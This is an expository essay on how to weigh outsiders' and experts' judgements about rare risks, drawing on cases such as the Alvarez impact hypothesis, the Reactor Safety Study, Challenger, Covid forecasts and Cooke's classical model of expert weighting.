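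Luis Alvarez began studying the extinction of the dinosaurs because his son Walter, a geologist, wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay had taken to form. Walter had collected the clay in Italy, and it marked the time of the extinction. Luis suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. If meteorite dust falls at a steady rate, the amount of iridium shows how much time has passed. The chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found about 30 times the normal level, far too much for a steady fall of dust to explain.

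The team considered whether an exploding star was responsible. Such an explosion would have left a particular form of plutonium, which they seemed to find in a first test. They found none in a second test, so they dropped the idea and proposed an asteroid about ten kilometres across. In 1991 researchers identified a buried crater in Mexico, roughly 180 kilometres wide, as the probable impact site.

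Alvarez told the *New York Times* in 1988 that palaeontologists were "really not very good scientists". But he needed them, because the iridium was evidence that something had hit the Earth, not that it had killed the dinosaurs. Many species seemed to have disappeared gradually before the impact. In 1982 the palaeontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained why a sudden extinction can look gradual. If a species leaves one findable fossil every 100,000 years on average, its last fossil will typically be about 100,000 years older than its extinction.

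### What Pauling did differently

Alvarez and Wegener were each expert in an important part of their question. Measuring tiny amounts of iridium in the clay was a problem for physicists and chemists, regardless of what the clay was evidence of. Pauling knew the chemistry of vitamin C, but he could not determine from it whether people who took the vitamin lived longer.

Alvarez also worked with a geologist, the sort of collaboration Ballantyne recommends. But Pauling worked with a surgeon, and the two still lacked the skill to design a fair trial. A partner from the other field must therefore have the particular skill that is missing.

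Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that people who judge another field have the skills and evidence to do so more often than most philosophers think, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. By this they mean taking a field's opinions and debates very seriously. Wegener did this when he answered the geologists' case for land bridges. Pauling engaged with the trials that contradicted him, and some of his objections were reasonable, but Ballantyne reports that he also accused the medical establishment of fraud. Alvarez's remark about palaeontologists shows that someone can defer badly and still be right.

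Whether the audience can check the claim may matter more than any of this. Wegener and Alvarez made their case mainly to scientists, who could look for more fossils or measure more clay. Pauling also appealed to the public, and most of his readers could not check whether he was right.

Because we know how these three stories ended, it is easy to find virtues in the two men who were right. But the same team, with the same skills and the same geologist, also investigated the exploding-star idea, which was wrong. An outsider can judge another field well and produce an idea worth testing that still turns out to be false.

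### Which part each person can judge

Many questions about unfamiliar risks, including whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, require expertise from more than one field. For example, Neil Levy notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that an expert on how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to say whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. An economist can estimate the lost income but not how many infections a lockdown would prevent. Both are partly outsiders, so it is more useful to ask which part of the question each can judge.

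For BSE, vets could estimate how many infected cattle had reached slaughterhouses, and pathologists could study which parts of the animal carried the infection. People in the meat trade knew which of those parts went into food. But nobody had direct evidence on whether people could catch the disease by eating them.

A specialist can still be useful if she states her conclusion conditionally, which Ballantyne counts as staying within her own field. A vet could have told the minister, "If BSE can infect people, many have already been exposed." She could be confident of that without knowing whether BSE infects people.

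An estimate of the whole risk still depends on the part that nobody can judge. Suppose people had certainly eaten meat infected with BSE, but the chance that BSE could infect humans could have been anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. The chance of human cases would have been just as uncertain, however much vets knew about cattle.

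## What goes wrong when a risk has no track record

Governments want a number even for risks with no track record, such as BSE, so experts estimate one by other means. They may list everything that could start a disaster and add up the chances, calculate the risk from a scientific theory, or infer it from how long things have gone well so far. All of these methods can produce a precise figure that is far too high or far too low.

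### Causes missing from the list

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and branches into its possible causes. Even if a type of reactor has never melted down, its pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, which they combine to estimate the chance of a meltdown. The estimate leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, however likely it is.

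*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when causes are missing, using the familiar problem of a car that won't start. Some college students saw a diagram of possible causes with six named branches, such as the battery, the ignition system and mischief, plus a branch for "all other problems". Others saw the same diagram with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

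Failures from the removed branches should have gone into "other". If the ignition system causes 14 failures in 100 and is not on the chart, "other" should be 14 higher. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the tree, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
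| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures into "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half of the missing failures, even though they dealt with the problem at work. An engineer listing the ways a new kind of reactor could fail has no such experience to help her notice a gap.

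One innocent explanation is that people trusted the researchers to have put the main causes on the chart. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against other explanations and identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates. Availability is the tendency to judge things likely when they come easily to mind, so a cause seems less likely when it is not on the chart.

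Cutting the tree also lowered people's estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. Splitting one branch into two, by contrast, led people to blame the same set of problems for about 30% more failures. An analyst who divides a risk they especially worry about into many small branches may therefore make it look more dangerous than it is.

Analysts can also miss a single cause that disables several safety systems at once. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in one emergency out of 10,000. But if a fire destroys both pumps in one emergency out of 1,000, the combined rate rises to about one in 900. In 1975, a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the core at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables for different safety systems ran close together.

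### The Reactor Safety Study

A few months after the fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor who led it. It was the first full attempt to calculate the chance of a major nuclear accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed in 1972 to combine fault trees with data from working reactors. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared try it yet.

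The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked it, and in 1977 the Commission asked seven specialists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the fault-tree method was sound and that regulators should use it more. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities in the study they reviewed were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds, the ranges meant to contain the true probabilities, were "greatly understated".

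Lewis and colleagues gave several reasons. Many of the study's failure rates rested on too little data. The study could not reliably estimate failures with a common cause, used some wrong statistical methods, and carried uncertainty through the calculation inconsistently. They also doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They said that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, so analysts need to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk.

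Most of these faults would make the risk look too low or too certain, but others would make it look too high. Regulators tend to assume the worst when a number is uncertain, and the study used many of their assumptions. The Browns Ferry fire illustrated a danger that the study may have underestimated, but operators there also improvised in the emergency, and the study did not account for their ability to do so.

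Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Some of the study's defenders conceded part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper named after the study's official number, cites a milder view from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by utilities. The institute thought the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly. The two sides disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low, but neither made a strong case that its range was wide enough.

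Most of the study's readers saw less of the uncertainty than its authors did. Lewis and colleagues found the full report almost impossible to follow. The public and policymakers usually read the executive summary, which did not emphasise the uncertainties enough. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the Commission stated in January 1979 that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

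Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators repeatedly misread what was happening. The study's list of dangers turned out to be more useful than its estimate of the total risk. It had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the Commission was not giving them enough priority.

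### When the argument itself may be wrong

A fault tree can include every cause and still give the wrong answer if the science behind it is mistaken. The physicist John Holdren made this objection to reactor studies in 1976. Slovic and colleagues quote him as saying that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis was so large that the tiny calculated risk was meaningless.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the same idea as a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the expert's argument is sound. Then

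P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself mistaken. The person relying on the calculation also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be unsound, and how likely the catastrophe is if so.

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. And even if it is flawed, we think the catastrophe is unlikely, say one in 1,000. Then:

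- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
- If the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Total: about 0.000001, or one in a million

The total is 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the experts improved their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

A one in 1,000 chance that a paper is flawed isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The share of flawed papers may be higher, since many are never retracted, although physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

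The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Keeping the other numbers the same, the total depends on it almost completely:

| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Nobody can therefore calculate the true risk from the formula, and "one in a million" is no better established than "one in a billion". But the formula does show that anyone who says "one in a billion" needs a reason to think the danger would be tiny even if their main argument failed. Sometimes there is one. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

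They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million, 100 times the original figure.

#### How good arguments fail

An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity generates heat inside the Earth, so checking his work would not have revealed the omission.

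The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics, but their model left out the energy from one form of lithium in the bomb. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Simpler mistakes can also ruin a calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

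Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Physicists calculated the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the physicists' argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

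Part of the reassurance was that similar collisions happen naturally and the Earth has survived. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived. The experts had missed a real flaw, but when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the old figure.

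Other physicists have given even smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one) for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If there was even a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁷ for the total to be that small. It's hard to see what could justify that much confidence when, by assumption, we have misunderstood the physics.

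People who are nearly sure of disaster need to allow for error as much as people who are nearly sure of safety. Doing so nearly always raises a very small risk estimate, because almost any other number is higher, and lowers a very large one. Suppose someone argues that a disaster is 99.9% certain. If her argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would then be 50%, the overall probability is about 95%. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

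### Twenty-four safe flights

A new technology builds up a record as soon as people use it, but a short run of successes is weak evidence of how likely a rare disaster is. NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

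The 24 successful flights were too few to show who was right. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1.

The history of other rockets was a better guide. NASA's range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate to a little below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned. They wrote that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

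Dam builders have made the same mistake. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, but Slovic and colleagues say engineers usually don't calculate the probability for a new dam. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved its problems. Each dam is new, as the Shuttle was, but the record of similar things is still some guide to the risk in both cases.

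NASA also had warnings from its own earlier flights, when hot gas eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the damage went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, that doesn't show the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

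Experience improves judgement when its lessons are quick and clear. The managers did get feedback, but they learned the wrong thing from it, because each safe landing made the same damage look more acceptable.

The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of those flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in 68. The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights is about 39% if the true risk per flight is one in 100, and about one in a million if it is one in 100,000. NASA changed the Shuttle after each accident, so the record is not a clean test of the 1986 estimates, but it is enough to reject the managers' figure of one in 100,000.

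Working closely with the hardware did not guarantee a cautious estimate, though, and engineers' estimates varied widely. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at one in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at one in 300 and an independent consultant put it at one or two in 100.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, points out that none of them had large statistical trials to rely on. NASA would still have had to decide whether to launch even if it had refused to use a rough probability.

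### Forecasting a new pandemic

In April 2020, Covid-19 had been spreading in Britain for only a few months, and nobody had seen how an epidemic of it would end. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast its effects by the end of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, doctors and epidemiologists. The researchers also looked separately at the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test.

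| Outcome by the end of 2020 | What happened | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | About 12 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | About 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Everyone also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the question, the experts' ranges contained the answer 36% to 57% of the time, the numerate laypeople's 10% to 27%, and all laypeople's 8% to 20%. The experts were overconfident, but someone who relied on a layperson instead would probably have done worse.

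Laypeople greatly underestimated how many people would catch the virus and greatly overestimated the share of those infected who would die. These errors partly cancelled, so their forecast of deaths was more accurate than the beliefs behind it. Their median forecast of deaths was about four times too low, while their forecast of infections was about 25 times too low.

The survey has weaknesses as a test of experts. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The researchers asked for a single best guess before the range, which tends to make ranges narrower. More fundamentally, all four questions were about one pandemic. If the winter of 2020 had been unusually mild for Covid, many more of the experts' ranges might have contained the number of deaths, even with the same forecasts in April. The comparison with laypeople is more reliable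 because both groups were forecasting the same events.

Some specialists in infectious-disease modelling also gave ranges that were too narrow. In mid-March 2020, a panel of 18 American modellers gave an 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 for the number of US cases reported by 29 March. The count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 had considered plausible. The panel did better on US deaths in 2020, with an 80% range that extended to 1.2 million and contained the eventual total of about 380,000. The modellers seem to have underestimated how much an epidemic could change in two weeks, even though they allowed for wide uncertainty over nine months.

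These forecasts were mostly too low, but epidemic experts don't always underestimate. Researchers later checked published forecasts of deaths from the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa and found that only 37% came within 50% of the real number. Four of the seven forecasts meant as best cases predicted more deaths than occurred. A government that discounted experts' warnings because of Ebola would have been badly prepared for Covid.

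### What experts count and what the public counts

Experts and the public often disagree about a new technology even when neither has much of a record to go on. Some of the disagreement is about facts. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare, dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated common, undramatic ones such as diabetes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, when strokes killed 11 times as many.

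Newspapers may be partly responsible for people's errors in judging risk. In two American papers, articles about accidents outnumbered articles about disease by more than three to one, although disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did. People's errors closely matched the coverage, but editors may also print what readers already worry about.

But people also mean different things by "risk". In the 1979 study of 30 hazards by Slovic's team, which Wright and colleagues question, experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, while laypeople's ratings did so much less. Students and members of the League of Women Voters expected nuclear power to kill the fewest people of any hazard in an ordinary year, but still rated it the most dangerous because they were thinking about what could happen in a very bad year.

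The public also cared about other features, such as whether people choose to take a risk, whether they can control it, whether it threatens future generations, and whether those who bear it get the benefits. This helps explain why people feared nuclear power but not medical X-rays, which also expose them to radiation.

Some specialists saw this as a mistake to correct. In 1979, Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee ranked hazards by how much they shorten the average life and argued that society's priorities should roughly follow that ranking. Slovic and colleagues replied that a ranking by average deaths leaves out things people reasonably care about. They also thought the public had some reason to distrust reassurances about nuclear power, because experts disagreed about it and had been wrong before, as when they let people watch atomic bomb tests from close by.

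The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work in 2002, was less willing to defend the public. He argued that when ordinary people and experts disagree about a risk, it is usually because the experts know more of the facts. Slovic's own data on causes of death give this argument some support, since someone who thinks homicide kills as many people as strokes is making a factual error rather than a value judgement.

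Experts and laypeople can disagree about a risk and both be right, because they are often answering different questions. Experts usually know more about the factual question of how many people a technology will kill. But an engineering degree gives no special authority on how much worse it is to kill 1,000 people at once than one at a time, which is a question of values. An expert who ranks hazards by average deaths is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the two are equally bad.

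Experts can settle factual questions about familiar hazards, such as strokes and car crashes, by counting cases. In 1980 they couldn't do that for reactor disasters, and Slovic and colleagues declined to say whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power judged its overall risk more accurately. The public can be too afraid of a vivid accident because it is easy to imagine, and experts can be too calm about a failure that nobody has imagined.

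## Methods for correcting expert estimates

An organisation that needs estimates from overconfident experts can ask its questions differently, train the experts beforehand, or average several people's answers. It can also test the experts on questions with known answers and rely mostly on those who do well. There is evidence for each method, but nearly all of it comes from questions with checkable answers.

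### Asking for a range in a different way

Researchers usually choose a level of confidence, such as 80%, and ask experts for lower and upper limits that match it. In the four-step version, the expert gives a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the range contains the true value. An analyst can later widen or narrow the ranges so that they all have the same level of confidence.

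The Overcoming Bias blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes the results of a study that tried this method on experts. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The 90% ranges in earlier studies often fell short by 30 to 50 points, so this looks like a large improvement. But those studies used different experts and questions, which may explain some of the difference.

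Splitting a question into parts seems to help less. Wright and colleagues asked people to judge the chances of separate events and of combinations of those events. Probabilities calculated from the separate judgments were no better calibrated than people's direct judgments of the combinations. If the estimates for the parts are biased, combining them can make the bias worse. Someone who gives each of three independent steps a 90% chance of success, when 80% would be right, ends up with a 73% chance that all three succeed instead of 51%.

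Calibration also depends on the units in which people give their estimates. In a study of short-term forecasts, such as whether the pound would fall below a dollar within two months, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they answered in probabilities than when they answered in odds.

### Training people to be less sure

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours, includes repeated quizzes with feedback, and teaches people to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. An analyst who says she is 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure. The course also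 tells people to start with very wide ranges, and to assume their answer is wrong and explain why.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities. Their ranges were much too narrow at first and improved by about one standard deviation, a large effect. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident at first and became more underconfident by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

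Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly made the analysts less confident about everything. If it had taught them to judge how much they knew, they should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions. The study had no control group, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement in ranges.

Lower confidence is still useful to someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. But Mandel and Barnes had earlier found that the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were already slightly underconfident, so a course like this could make those forecasts worse. An organisation should find out whether its experts are overconfident or underconfident before paying to train them.

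Researchers disagree about whether feedback alone improves calibration. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which people's calibration improved after they learned how their confidence compared with their accuracy, but they also cite more mixed results from telling people only the right answers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) holds that telling people the right answers does not improve calibration.

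In that paper's experiment, 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictured white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time. Some saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Others saw probabilities that matched its accuracy and so were more extreme, and the rest saw only its verdicts. When everyone later worked without the AI, calibration error fell only among those who had seen the cautious probabilities, by about a third. They did not clearly improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones. Like the analysts, they may mostly have learned to be less confident.

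### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to correct for overconfidence by testing experts and giving more weight to the estimates of those who do well. His "classical model" is a form of structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The five thousand ranges that Lin and Bier analysed come from studies of this kind.

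Organisers can test experts with seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the organisers can check. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions were about past changes in food prices, and the target questions, the ones the researchers wanted answered, were about future changes.

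The procedure works like this:

1. For every seed question and target question, each expert gives a value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
2. The analyst uses the seed questions to score each expert's calibration.
3. The analyst scores how informative each expert is, which depends on how narrow her ranges are.
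4. The analyst multiplies the two scores.
5. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The others get weight in proportion to the product of their scores.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

#### Scoring calibration

An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will be below her lowest value, 45% between her lowest and middle values, 45% between her middle and highest values, and 5% above her highest value. The analyst compares these expected shares with the observed ones by calculating the relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

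relative entropy = sum over the four bins of observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. Suppose Ana answers ten seed questions. Three of the true answers are below her range, three are above it, and two are in each middle bin, so her observed shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

- Outer bins: 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) = 1.075
- Middle bins: 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45) = −0.324
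- Relative entropy: 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

The analyst multiplies this by twice the number of questions, which gives 20 × 0.751 = 15.0. If Ana were perfectly calibrated and the questions were independent, this figure would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. Her calibration score is the chance, under those assumptions, of getting a figure at least that large, which is about 0.002.

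Ben has one true answer below his range, one above it and four in each of the middle bins. His relative entropy is 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, which corresponds to a score of 0.83. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time, which is different from Ben having an 83% chance of being well calibrated.

The table adds two more experts.

| Expert | Observed shares | Relative entropy | Multiplied by 20 | Calibration score |
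|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Carla | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| Dev | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

Carla's 90% ranges contained the truth nine times out of ten, so her hit rate is exactly on target. But every true answer was above her middle value, which would happen to a calibrated expert only about once in 1,000 sets of ten questions. She consistently guesses too low, which shows up in her calibration score but not in her hit rate. Dev's ranges contained all ten true answers. He scores lower than Ben because a calibrated expert should miss about one time in ten, but he loses little because ten questions without a miss is not surprising.

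#### Scoring informativeness

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also rewards narrow ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the usual method. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that interval.

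If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15, which is about twice as high.

Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. Suppose Ana's information score is 1.15 and Ben's is 0.55. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives about 0.002 for Ana and 0.46 for Ben, so she gets less than half of one per cent of the weight.

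The analyst scores the combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the best score. This often leaves very few experts with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 12 of them, a common version of the method gave the same result as the best expert alone.

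### What averaging does without any test

Much of the benefit of consulting several experts may come from averaging their estimates with equal weights. Cooke and two co-authors reviewed 530 experts and found that about three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. A calibrated expert would score that low only about one time in 20. But when Colson and Cooke gave every expert on a panel equal weight, the combined distribution scored below 0.05 in only one of 33 studies.

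When an analyst combines experts' ranges, the result depends on what is averaged. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging their probability distributions gives a range of about 0 to 11, which reflects their disagreement. Averaging the limits is easier and common, but it produced calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

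Averaging distributions can also improve the best guess. In the salmonella study, the average of the 48 experts' middle values was 533, far above the true 200, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the middle values was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as far as the median of the performance-weighted distribution. Errors were therefore about 32% smaller with equal weights and 39% smaller with performance weights, though they call the latter a 65% improvement. The performance-weighted figure also seems to come from the same questions that set the weights, which would overstate the benefit.

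Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then for n experts

standard deviation of the average error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging the estimates of ten experts whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the typical error to 32% of a single expert's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces it only to 74%, and averaging a thousand only to 71%.

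Organisers can reduce this correlation by collecting each expert's estimate before the experts confer. The researchers on Brexit and food prices did this to limit peer influence. But collecting estimates privately doesn't help when everyone has read the same papers. If all four members of Southwood's working party relied on the 200 years of experience with scrapie, asking 40 more people who relied on it would have made the estimate seem more certain without making it much more accurate.

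When each expert gives only a single estimate, analysts often take the median because one extreme answer hardly affects it. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 is 20, but the median is 3. But for rare disasters, the median can hide a serious disagreement. If four experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million and a fifth puts it at one in ten, the median is one in a million and the mean is about one in 50. The fifth expert may be careless, or she may have noticed a flaw in the argument that the others rely on. Analysts have to ask her about her reasoning, because they can't determine which is true by averaging the estimates.

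### Does it help to weight experts by performance?

Reputation is a poor substitute for testing when deciding how much weight to give each expert, though it would be easier to use. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts' opinions of each other were a consistently poor guide to how they did. Cooke also writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

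Test scores are a better guide, but it is hard to tell how much weighting experts by them improves a panel's answers. The answers to the target questions rarely become known, so researchers have to judge the method by the seed questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an early comparison by Cooke and Goossens graded the method on the same seed questions that had set the weights. The comparison also used the method's own scores to measure success, which may have favoured the method.

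To avoid testing the weights on the same questions used to set them, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested the weighted panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times if the two were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42.

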